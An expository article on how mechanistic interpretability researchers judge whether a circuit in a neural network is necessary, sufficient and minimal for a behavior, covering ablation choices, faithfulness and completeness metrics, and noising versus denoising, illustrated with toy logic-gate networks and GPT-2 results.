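# Necessity, sufficiency and minimality as criteria for explaining what a neural network does

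## What does it mean for part of a network to explain a behavior?

Necessity, sufficiency and minimality are criteria for judging claims that a small part of an artificial neural network produces a particular behavior of the network. A part is sufficient for a behavior if the behavior persists when everything else is disabled. It is necessary if the behavior is impaired when that part is disabled. A sufficient part is minimal if it contains nothing superfluous. Researchers use these criteria mostly in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's internals how it arrives at its outputs.

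A neural network is a long calculation. A language model, for instance, turns each word or piece of a word (a token) into a list of numbers, transforms those numbers through many layers of arithmetic, and ends with a score for every token that might come next. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic. Anyone who has a copy of the network can read every intermediate number, or activation, and can overwrite it and let the calculation continue. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with weather, brains and economies, whose small-scale variables nobody can measure or manipulate with perfect precision, and points out that in one sense the low-level causal facts about a network are already known. A list of billions of multiplications is a complete causal account of why a model wrote "Paris", but it doesn't help a human reader. A usable explanation has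 to leave out nearly everything, and necessity, sufficiency and minimality are attempts to specify what it may leave out.

### Components, behaviors and circuits

To find which parts of a network matter, researchers first divide it into parts. They draw the network as a graph, with components as the nodes and an arrow wherever one component's output feeds into another. A component is any unit that an experimenter can intervene on separately, and a single arrow can count as one too. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, the usual components are attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of simple units called neurons that process each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a shared running total, the residual stream, from which later components take their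 inputs, so the graph is dense. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, has about 32,000 connections.

Researchers choose how finely to divide a network. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes researchers stopping at whole attention heads and MLPs, going down to single neurons, or treating the same head at different positions in a sentence as separate nodes. So a claim that no smaller part explains a behavior applies only at the chosen level of detail.

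"Behavior" here means a pattern of outputs on a specified set of inputs, measured by a stated metric. Conmy and colleagues give the example of the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. The metric is the probability on the numbers above 17 minus the probability on the rest. Another much-studied behavior comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The paper's main metric is the logit difference, which is the raw score for the right name minus the raw score for the wrong one. How well the model appears to perform depends on the metric. Over 100,000 such sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56 and the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the average probability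 on the right name was only 49%, because other continuations are also possible.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that somebody proposes as the explanation of a behavior. For the Mary-and-John task, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit with 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a much simpler circuit in a toy language model, made up of two heads and the connection between them. The model's input contains "D" followed by "urs" (the start of the name Dursley), and later "D" again. The first head stores, at the position of "urs", the information that "D" came just before. The second head, working at the new "D", uses that information to find "urs" and raise its score as the next token.

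### Taking a part out

Researchers test such a proposal by disabling components and observing how the network's behavior changes. Geiger and colleagues liken this to lesion studies in neuroscience, which infer a brain region's function from what goes wrong after it is damaged. Disabling a network component is called ablation. It involves replacing an activation with another value, because the rest of the calculation still requires a number as input.

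The simplest replacement for an activation is zero. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on an activation's usual level as a kind of constant, so setting it to zero disrupts them arbitrarily instead of just removing information. They instead used the activation's average over many reference sentences, which removes the information that varies among the sentences and keeps what they share. The reference sentences had the same grammar as the originals but three unrelated names, so ablating a head removed its information about which name was which and kept its grammatical information.

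A third option is to copy in the activation that the component has on another input. Conmy and colleagues prefer this, following an argument that zeros and averages both push the network into states that no real input would produce. The choice of the other input determines what the test can detect. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), copying activations from "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" can expose components that process the landmark, but not those that detect English, whose activations are the same in both runs.

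Noising means copying activations from a run on an altered input into the original run, to see whether the behavior breaks. Denoising means running the network on the altered input and restoring some of the original activations, to see whether the behavior comes back. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric.

### The criteria in set notation

Let G be the set of all the network's components, C ⊆ G a circuit, and G∖C everything outside it. Write m(S) for the value of the metric, averaged over the chosen inputs, when the components in S work normally and all others are ablated. Then m(G) describes the intact network, m(C) the circuit by itself, m(G∖C) the network without the circuit, and m(∅) the floor, with every component ablated. For a metric on which higher is better:

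- C is sufficient if m(C) ≈ m(G).
- C is necessary if m(G∖C) is clearly lower than m(G).
- C is minimal if it is sufficient and no proper subset of it is sufficient.

A circuit's faithfulness is how close m(C) comes to m(G), and researchers usually report it as a graded score rather than a yes or no.

In a sufficiency test, the other components still feed in their replacement values, so the circuit is sufficient "by itself" only given that input. If those values are averages, they carry a good deal of constant information. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, make this dependence on other components part of the definition. They call a circuit sufficient if it shows the behavior when added to some minimal subnetwork, which may be empty.

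The test for whether C is sufficient ablates G∖C, the rest of the network, and so does the test for whether G∖C is necessary. If the behavior survives, C is sufficient and G∖C is unnecessary. This result doesn't show whether C is necessary, because testing that requires ablating C.

An explanation should also be minimal because, as Chang and Bergen observe, the full network is both necessary and sufficient for everything it does, which makes it a poor explanation of any particular behavior. But minimality is laborious to establish. Removing the parts of a circuit one at a time can mislead, because a circuit may break when any single component is removed and still work when several are removed together (*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026). To be certain that no smaller circuit would work, one has to test every subset, and a circuit of only 13 connections has 8,192 of them (*Circuit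 Condensation*, 2026).

Necessity is also defined in more than one way. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a circuit necessary if ablating it degrades the behavior, while Chang and Bergen require that ablating it remove the behavior. In the notation above, degrading the behavior means that m(G∖C) is lower than m(G), and removing it means that m(G∖C) falls to about m(∅). Many results fall between the two. Suppose an ablation halved the logit difference on every Mary-and-John sentence. The average would fall from 3.56 to 1.78, but the network would still favor the right name in exactly as many sentences as before, so an experimenter who counted correct answers would find no effect.

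It also matters whether one removes a single component or a set. When Wang and colleagues knocked out GPT-2 small's MLPs one at a time, the model still did the Mary-and-John task well, except when the first layer's MLP was removed. When they knocked out all eleven later MLPs together, the model could no longer do the task. The set of eleven was therefore necessary for the behavior, although removing any one of them did not abolish it. Single ablations alone would have suggested that the later MLPs hardly matter. Damage also doesn't simply add up as more components are removed. Wang and colleagues found heads that push against the right name, so removing their direct contribution raises the logit difference.

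### Two toy networks

Real networks are messy, so it helps to have cases in which every answer is clear. Heimersheim and Nanda use AND and OR gates to reason about circuits, and we can do something similar with two tiny networks.

Each network has an input X, which is 0 or 1, and two components, A and B, which both copy X. The OR network outputs 1 if at least one component is 1, and the AND network outputs 1 only if both are. On ordinary inputs both networks return X, so we can't distinguish them by their outputs. The behavior to explain is the output 1 when X = 1. A and B are then both 1, and we ablate a component by overwriting it with 0.

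| Ablated | Still working | Output of OR network | Output of AND network |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A | B | 1 | 0 |
| B | A | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | nothing | 0 | 0 |

In the OR network, ablating A leaves the output at 1 because B still supplies a 1, so A is not necessary and {B} is sufficient. The network is symmetric, so B is not necessary either and {A} is also sufficient. The output drops to 0 only when both are ablated. In the AND network, ablating either part drops the output to 0, so each is necessary and the only sufficient set is {A, B}.

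Both patterns have counterparts in real networks. Heimersheim and Nanda compare AND gates to components that work in series, such as a head that depends on an earlier one, and OR gates to components that work in parallel. The two heads that complete "Dursley" work in series. Chang and Bergen apply the same contrast to circuits. In their account, a circuit that redundantly performs a behavior is sufficient but not necessary, and one that alone performs a step of the behavior is necessary but not sufficient.

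In the OR network, no set of components is necessary, sufficient and minimal. {A} and {B} are each sufficient and minimal but not necessary, while {A, B} is sufficient and necessary but not minimal, because either member could be removed. In the AND network, {A, B} meets all three criteria. One solution is to loosen minimality. Chang and Bergen describe a version, which they trace to Wang and colleagues, that allows a part to be included if removing it makes a difference after some other removal. {A, B} then counts as minimal in the OR network, since B matters once A is gone. But this means a set can be called minimal even when one of its members could be removed without changing the behavior.

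### One output or many

The table above covers one input, X = 1. If X = 0, both networks output 0, and ablating to 0 changes nothing because A and B are already 0. A fairer test replaces a component's value with its value on the other input, which is 1 here. This test gives the reverse of the results for X = 1. In the OR network, switching A to 1 flips the output, so A is necessary for the output 0. In the AND network, the output stays 0 because B is still 0, so A is not necessary.

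Averaging over both inputs gives one number for the whole task, but it hides that A's role differs between the two networks on every input. In the OR network, ablating A with its value from the other input makes the answer wrong for X = 0 but leaves it correct for X = 1. In the AND network, the effects are reversed. If the two inputs are equally common, accuracy falls from 100% to 50% in both networks.

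"Explains" can therefore mean identifying what produced a particular output on a particular input, or identifying what the network relies on across a range of inputs. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) distinguishes explaining why a model answers one query as it does from explaining how it implements a skill, which researchers represent by a dataset of queries that require it. Most published circuits explain skills. But in the sort of case Wu and Barez have in mind, a clinician asks why a medical system recommended surgery for one patient, and a circuit that explains the system's behavior on average may not answer that question.

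Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced circuits for individual prompts in the Mary-and-John task and found distinctly different circuits for different prompt formats. The circuits varied with the order of the names in GPT-2 small, and with finer details of wording in Pythia-160M, another small language model. If different formats use different components, a component could be necessary for one prompt and not used for another, and a circuit for the whole task may include more components than any single prompt uses.

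General claims are limited too, because a patching result holds only for the distribution of prompts used to obtain it, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. "The network relies on A" is short for "on inputs like these, with this metric and this kind of ablation, the network relies on A". Theories of actual causation, which philosophers and computer scientists developed for single events, are relevant to the question about one output, but the OR network is a problem for them too.

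Recent experiments show both toy patterns in trained models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracts circuits for 16 prompts in the style of simple stories, and a median of 12 neurons is enough to reproduce the prediction almost in full. For some prompts, though, ablating the circuit leaves much of the predicted token's probability intact, which suggests redundant pathways. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how four language models handle the distinction between living and lifeless things. Its sufficient circuits are often large and spread out, yet ablating only the 20 top-ranked connections almost eliminates the behavior. A researcher who requires sufficiency would accept the 12 neurons as an explanation and probably reject the 20 connections as too little, while one who requires necessity would accept the connections and doubt the neurons.

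## How do researchers test a circuit for necessity, sufficiency and minimality?

Most of the tests now in use go back to work on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. In 2022, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for this task and three criteria for evaluating such proposals: faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Later researchers kept the names but changed the tests, so two papers that both report "completeness" may describe different experiments.

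### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification, because "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". They compute their averages over reference sentences, which for the Mary-and-John sentence would be something like "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". This sentence has no single right answer because no name occurs twice.

The circuit works in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and the name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output. Each of the 26 heads belongs to the circuit only at the position in the sentence where it performs its role, so the circuit contains 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

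Write F(C) for the average logit difference when every head outside C is ablated, and M for the full model. This is the m(C) of the previous section with the logit difference as the metric. The three criteria are then:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: for every subset K of C, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small.
- Minimality: for every component v in C there is some set K of other components in C for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

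The faithfulness test measures sufficiency. The full model scores 3.56 and the circuit scores 0.46 less, which is 87% of the full score. But Wang and colleagues did not ablate the MLPs in this test, so it shows only that the 26 heads are sufficient when all the MLPs work normally.

The OR network from the previous section shows why the other two criteria involve K. Suppose the proposed circuit is {A}. It is perfectly faithful, since A alone produces the output 1. If K = {A}, removing K leaves the circuit empty, so it outputs 0, while the full network still has B and outputs 1. The outputs differ because the proposed circuit leaves out B.

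Removing either member of {A, B} alone changes nothing, but the minimality test allows researchers to remove a set K of other components first. With K = {B}, removing A takes the output from 1 to 0, so A passes. Wang and colleagues needed this allowance because their circuit includes backup heads that take over only once the name movers are removed.

Minimality requires only one K that works, and the researcher is free to look for it. Completeness must hold for every K, and 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. A researcher can therefore demonstrate minimality, but for completeness can in practice only report finding no K that violates it.

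In 2022, Wang and colleagues found, for every head, a set K that gave the head an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. This is a low threshold, and some heads barely met it. To test completeness, they tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the circuit stayed close to the model each time. They then built K one head at a time, always adding the head that most widened the gap between circuit and model. This produced sets for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what they had in common.

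They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right name's score. It differed from the model by only 0.1, so it was at least as faithful as the full circuit. Random and whole-class knockouts showed that it was incomplete, which is the paper's best evidence that completeness tests can catch flaws that faithfulness tests miss. But both circuits failed about equally badly under the head-by-head search.

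### Completeness turns into removal

Checking all 67 million subsets is impractical, so later researchers looked for a substitute. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, argued that sampling subsets gives an unreliable approximation. They proposed removing the whole circuit and measuring how well the rest of the network does the task. If it still does well, the circuit left something out. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses the same test, measuring how much the network's output changes when the circuit is removed.

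Both this test and faithfulness are special cases of the original formula. When K = ∅, F(C) must be close to F(M), which is faithfulness. When K = C, F(M∖C) must be close to F(∅), so the network without the circuit does no better than a fully ablated network. This is the removal test, and it tests necessity in the strong sense, in which ablation abolishes the behavior. Completeness in the original sense therefore implies both sufficiency and necessity, as Chang and Bergen also conclude. They suggest testing those two weaker properties instead, because the original criterion is often intractable.

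A network with three components, A, B and D, shows how much weaker they are. Each component copies the input X, and the network outputs 1 if D is 1 and at least one of A and B is 1. In this example, X = 1, and we ablate a component by overwriting its value with 0.

| Still working | Output |
|---|---|
| A, B and D (the whole network) | 1 |
| A and D (the proposed circuit) | 1 |
| B (the network without the circuit) | 0 |
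| D (the circuit without A) | 0 |
| B and D (the network without A) | 1 |

The circuit {A, D} is faithful, it needs both of its members, and the behavior disappears when we remove it. But it omits B, which does the same job as A. The removal test doesn't detect this omission because removing D alone stops the output. The original criterion detects it with K = {A}, because when we remove A from both the circuit and the network, the circuit outputs 0 and the network outputs 1.

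*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) says that many circuits may reach a given level of faithfulness, but a circuit that is both faithful and complete should be relatively unique. In this small network, the claim holds for completeness in the original sense, because only the full set {A, B, D} satisfies it. The claim fails for the removal test, which both {A, D} and {B, D} pass.

Minimality changed as well. Rai and colleagues report that researchers often test it by ablating components of the circuit at random, and that some call it sparsity. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* uses "sparsity" to mean only that the circuit should be as small as possible. A low component count is easy to check but doesn't show that each component contributes.

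### How big a difference counts?

All of these criteria depend on words like "small" and "large". Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, point out that a score such as 87% is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. They replaced the raw scores with statistical tests and applied three strict ones to six published circuits.

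Shi and colleagues' equivalence test is a strict test of sufficiency. It counts how often the circuit outperforms the full model on individual prompts. If the two are equally good, the circuit should score higher on about half the prompts, and Shi and colleagues allow a deviation of ten percentage points. This is much harder to pass than a comparison of averages, because a circuit that reached 87% of the model's score on every prompt would never outperform the model.

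To test for necessity, researchers remove the circuit and check whether the damaged network's performance is statistically independent of the intact network's. If the damaged network still tends to do better on the prompts where the intact one does better, the damaged network retains some information about the task.

The minimality test compares the circuit's connections with connections that presumably do nothing. The researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new connections, and record how much the score changes. They repeat this thousands of times to learn how much change to expect. If removing one of the circuit's own connections changes the score no more than expected, they call that connection unnecessary.

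Two of the six circuits came from tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from written programs, so the correct circuits were known in advance. These two met the criteria, as expected. The other four came from trained networks. The induction circuit, which completes "Dursley" from an earlier occurrence, passed the independence and minimality tests. A circuit that predicts argument names in Python documentation passed the minimality test. The indirect-object circuit and the circuit for the "1517 to 15" task failed all three tests. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the "1517 to 15" circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

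This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding of an effect for every head, because the tests differ. Shi and colleagues remove connections instead of heads, and they don't first knock out some set K, so a connection with a working duplicate counts as unnecessary. Passing the equivalence or independence test isn't conclusive, because it means only that the test detected no significant discrepancy, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it would miss a real one.

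They also ran less strict tests, which compare a circuit with random ones. The indirect-object circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so it is clearly not an arbitrary selection. For all four circuits from trained networks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the same number of random connections from outside it. But when the random connections could come from anywhere in the model, removing the circuit did not always do more damage.

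Shi and colleagues found that, on the indirect-object and "1517 to 15" tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened when they replaced activations with those from altered prompts, but not when they used zeros. F(∅), the score with the entire model removed, is therefore not always the lowest score, and they conclude that removal effects alone cannot establish a circuit's quality.

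### The same circuit under different ablations

If the choice between zeros and altered prompts can have such an effect on removal, it could matter for sufficiency too. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six decisions behind any such test:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths
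- what value to put in
- whether to ablate at all positions in the sentence or only some
- whether to destroy the original signal or restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues had got a score of 87% by ablating heads at specific positions, using average activations. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the score rose substantially. With specific positions, its median was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model does. The score fell when they ablated at all positions. It also fell when they used activations from single altered prompts instead of averages, although for connections that difference was not statistically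 significant. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit favored the wrong name. Averaging over more reference sentences raised the score.

The percentage also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the percentage, but one could instead take the percentage for each prompt and average those. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. Averaging the percentages gives (75% + 500%)/2, or about 288%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, where a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They also found wide variation among ordinary prompts. Because errors in opposite directions can cancel, the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single sentences.

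A finer test of a circuit can be stricter or more lenient than a coarser one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models. It compared keeping only the connections that a search algorithm had selected with keeping every outgoing connection of any component that had at least one selected. Keeping the extra connections raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. For the indirect-object circuit, however, the finer test gave the higher score.

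Some of these decisions have a right answer. Miller and colleagues argue that if a circuit is a list of connections, one should ablate connections. The choice of replacement value is less clear-cut, as they show with a tiny compiled transformer that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same in every input of a given length. The connection therefore seems irrelevant when its activation is replaced with one from another input, but essential when the activation is replaced with zeros, which remove the information. Three search algorithms had previously seemed to miss part of the correct circuit for this task. They had used activations from other inputs, while the list of correct connections was based on replacement with zeros. Once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both,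 every algorithm recovered the circuit perfectly.

The value used to replace activations outside a circuit partly determines which behavior the circuit has to explain. If those activations were set to zero, the indirect-object circuit would have to determine that a name comes next as well as which name. Average activations already indicate that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose between the names.

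This also helps with a dispute between Yu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues over whether to replace removed activations with zeros. Yu and colleagues regard zeros as the strictest form of removal, because averages and copied activations leave traces of information behind. They report that published circuits perform close to chance in isolation when the rest of the network is set to zero. Wang and colleagues had avoided zeros as arbitrary and noisy. The near-chance result shows that those circuits cannot perform the whole task alone, but Wang and colleagues had claimed only that their circuit chooses between the names when the rest of the network supplies its usual background.

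### One score for many circuit sizes

Most search algorithms don't output a single circuit. They rank all components or connections by estimated importance, and the researcher decides how many to keep. A method can then look better just because someone chose a more favorable cutoff. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB* (short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), remove that choice by testing each ranking at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. At each size they compute

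Faithfulness(C) = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)),

which is 0 if the circuit does no better than a fully ablated network and 1 if it matches the intact one. They then plot this against the proportion of connections kept and summarize the curve in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the horizontal line at 1, and lower is better.

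CPR and CMD disagree when a circuit outperforms the full model. In the indirect-object task, some attention heads reduce the model's preference for the right name. A circuit that leaves them out can score above 1, which raises its CPR but makes its CMD worse. Mueller and colleagues think researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two aims: finding the parts that help a behavior and finding every part that affects it. CPR suits the first aim and CMD the second.

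Both measures also account for size, since a ranking does well only if its small circuits are already faithful. But they assess minimality only by comparison: a good CMD shows that one ranking needs fewer connections than another to be faithful, but not whether any particular circuit contains unnecessary connections. Neither measure involves removing the circuit, so a method could rank first on both without anyone having tested necessity.

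The benchmark results also show that a method for finding circuits can work well in one model and poorly in another. Exact patching, which measures the effect of each connection by ablating it alone, had an almost perfect CMD of 0.02 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. On the same task in another small model, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, its CMD was 0.49, compared with 0.72 for a random ranking and 0.03 for a faster approximate method. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have done worse because it is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples. They also suggest that the effect of ablating connections one at a time may not reliably predict the effect of ablating many together.

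### The measures in use in 2026

Researchers in 2026 routinely report a removal test next to faithfulness. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use the faithfulness formula above together with

Completeness(C) = (F(M∖C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)).

This is completeness in the later sense, so an ideal circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes measuring both as the standard protocol. Arora and colleagues applied it to subject-verb agreement, where a model must continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons came close to the ideal on both scores.

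In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) score removal so that a higher number means removing the circuit does more damage. Their "kill" score is (F(M) − F(M∖C)) / (F(M) − F(∅)), which equals 1 minus the completeness score. Although either score can be converted to the other, the published numbers aren't comparable, because Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues test only attention heads and use activations from altered prompts, whereas Arora and colleagues use averages. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* calls removal "comprehensiveness".

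Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, report what they call "necessity" and "sufficiency", again for subject-verb agreement. They measure the gap between the log-probabilities of the two verb forms. Necessity is the share of that gap that disappears when they replace the circuit's activations with averages. To test sufficiency, they run the model on "The key to the cabinet", copy in the circuit's activations from "The keys to the cabinet", and measure how far the gap moves toward its value for "keys". This is a form of denoising, and it leaves everything outside the circuit working. They don't ablate the rest of the network because it is hard to say what "the rest" should include when testing a single component.

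| Measure | What researchers do | Ideal | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Ablate everything outside the circuit | 1 | Sufficiency |
| CPR and CMD (Mueller and colleagues) | Compute faithfulness at many sizes | High CPR, CMD of 0 | Sufficiency, with credit for small size |
| Completeness, later sense (Arora and colleagues) | Ablate the circuit | 0 | Necessity |
| Kill (Vaidyanathan and colleagues) | Ablate the circuit | 1 | Necessity |
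| Net (Vaidyanathan and colleagues) | Ablate the circuit and subtract the average damage to other tasks | 1 | Necessity for this task in particular |
| Necessity (Yao and colleagues) | Replace the circuit's activations with averages | 100% | Necessity |
| Sufficiency (Yao and colleagues) | Copy in the circuit's activations from the paired sentence | 100% | Sufficiency, with the rest of the network running |

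To find a small circuit, Yao and colleagues rank neurons by estimated importance and take the fewest top-ranked neurons that together reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. In the model Pythia-1B, the circuit had 42 neurons after 8,000 training steps and 21 after 18,000, although the model had mastered agreement by step 2,000. The 50% threshold is lenient. If the gap is +3 for "key" and −3 for "keys", a sufficiency of 50% brings it to 0, where the model is undecided between "is" and "are". A necessity of 50% means that ablation halves the model's preference. The circuit is also the smallest only among sets taken from the top of one ranking, since nobody searched the other subsets.

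Net measures whether the damage from removing a circuit is specific to its intended task, which none of the three 2022 criteria test. Removing a circuit could ruin a task because the circuit does that task, or because it contains general-purpose parts that many tasks depend on. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore take the damage to the intended task and subtract the average damage to the other tasks in their set. In Qwen3-1.7B, one popular ranking method matched the best methods on kill for four tasks out of five, but its net score was negative on three, meaning that removing those circuits hurt the other tasks more, on average, than the intended one.

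They also object that CPR and CMD give the step from 1% to 2% of the network the same weight as the step from 50% to 51%, even though almost any ranking has recovered the behavior by 50%. Their alternative, the circuit recognition score, averages over sizes on a logarithmic scale and gives no extra credit for values above 1. It can be applied to faithfulness, kill or net.

The choice of summary metric can change which circuits score best. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare two rankings for subject-verb agreement. The early ranking recovers the behavior from the smallest circuits onward, while the late one recovers nothing until circuits include about 1% of the network, then overshoots. The late ranking scores better on CPR (1.01 to 0.94) and very slightly better on CMD, but the early one scores better on the circuit recognition score (0.76 to 0.59). On the MIB tasks, a rival method, Matryoshka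 Attribution, beat theirs on CPR, mostly by overshooting. But when they summed 1 − CMD over twelve model-task pairs, where 12 would be perfect, their circuits scored 9.1 and the rival's scored 1.0.

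## Why do necessity tests and sufficiency tests pick out different parts?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained their search method to find attention heads whose removal breaks a behavior. Matryoshka Attribution looks for heads that preserve the behavior when everything else is ablated. The two methods were compared on fifteen combinations of model and task. Removing the circuits found by Vaidyanathan and colleagues did more damage in twelve of them, but Matryoshka Attribution's circuits were more faithful in eight. The methods' different aims can't fully explain these results. How the parts of a network combine also matters, because in the AND network both aims lead to the same set, {A, B}.

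### Noising and denoising step by step

Both procedures need two prompts. Take "The Colosseum is in", which the model should continue with "Rome", as the original prompt and "The Louvre is in" as the altered one. To noise a component, researchers

1. run the network on the altered prompt and save the component's activation;
2. run the network on the original prompt, overwrite the component's activation with the saved one, and let everything after it recompute;
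3. check how far the answer has moved from "Rome" toward "Paris".

To denoise the component, they copy its activation from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run and check whether the model answers "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda read noising as a test of which activations are necessary to maintain the behavior and denoising as a test of which are sufficient to restore it, and neither result implies the other.

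A little algebra shows why. Suppose the output depends on two components, A and B. Write f(a, b) for the output, where 1 stands for a component's value on the original prompt and 0 for its value on the altered prompt. Then

- the noising effect of A is f(1, 1) − f(0, 1);
- the denoising effect of A is f(1, 0) − f(0, 0).

Noising and denoising A both compare the output with A at 1 to the output with A at 0. They differ only in B, which stays at its original value of 1 during noising and its altered value of 0 during denoising. For an AND gate, the noising effect is 1 − 0 = 1 and the denoising effect is 0 − 0 = 0, because restoring A does nothing while B is still 0. For an OR gate, the noising effect is 1 − 1 = 0 and the denoising effect is 1 − 0 = 1. So researchers who noise one component at a time find both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate, and those who denoise one at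 a time find the reverse.

Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect gives f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) − f(1, 0) + f(0, 0), which statisticians call the interaction between A and B. It is 1 for an AND gate, −1 for an OR gate, and 0 if the effects of A and B add. The two tests give A the same score only when the interaction is 0.

Chains of components produce a different kind of disagreement. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the score of "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and the inputs for both words, while denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head alone doesn't help, since the neuron also needs "Peace". Restoring the neuron is enough because its saved activation comes from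 a run in which all the earlier steps worked, so the activation already contains their result.

Denoising therefore finds a cross-section of the circuit, a set of parts through which all the relevant information passes. Such a set can fail the faithfulness test because, if researchers keep these parts and noise everything before them, the parts recompute from the wrong inputs and the behavior is lost. For the same reason, Yao and colleagues' "sufficiency" score is easier to satisfy than faithfulness.

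Researchers sometimes test sufficiency by copying activations between prompts but test necessity by deleting a component. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) analyzes this combination in a simplified model where several components send signals to one receiver. The effect of copying depends on how much a component's signal differs between the two prompts, while the effect of deletion depends on the signal's size on one prompt. The paper proves that neither quantity bounds the other without further assumptions. For example, if a component's signal is 10 on one prompt and 9 on the other, copying it would have little effect, but deleting it might have a large one.

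*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers often call a set of components "the mechanism" after showing only that patching those components changes the behavior. It recommends testing in both directions.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues generalize the gate idea by examining how connections combine at each component that receives several of them. Besides AND and OR gates, they define ADDER gates, in which each connection contributes a share, so each connection removed reduces the receiver's effect on the output.

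The inputs of an ADDER don't interact, so noising and denoising both find them. Chen and colleagues use this to label connections by searching for a circuit twice, once by noising and once by denoising. They label a connection AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appears in both.

Their toy example contains all three gates. Four components, A1 to A4, are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. B1 is A1 AND A2, B2 is A3 OR A4, and the output is B1 + B2, which is 2 on the original prompt. Noising A1 or A2 alone lowers the output to 1, while noising A3 or A4 alone changes nothing. On the altered prompt, where the output is 0, restoring A3 or A4 alone raises it to 1, while restoring A1 or A2 alone changes nothing.

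We can also test these four inputs in sets. The output stays at 2 only if B1 and B2 are both 1. B1 requires both A1 and A2, and B2 requires either A3 or A4, so the smallest sets that preserve the output are {A1, A2, A3} and {A1, A2, A4}. The output falls to 0 only if B1 and B2 are both 0. Removing either A1 or A2 switches off B1, but switching off B2 requires removing both A3 and A4, so the smallest sets whose removal reduces the output to 0 are {A1, A3, A4} and {A2, A3, A4}.

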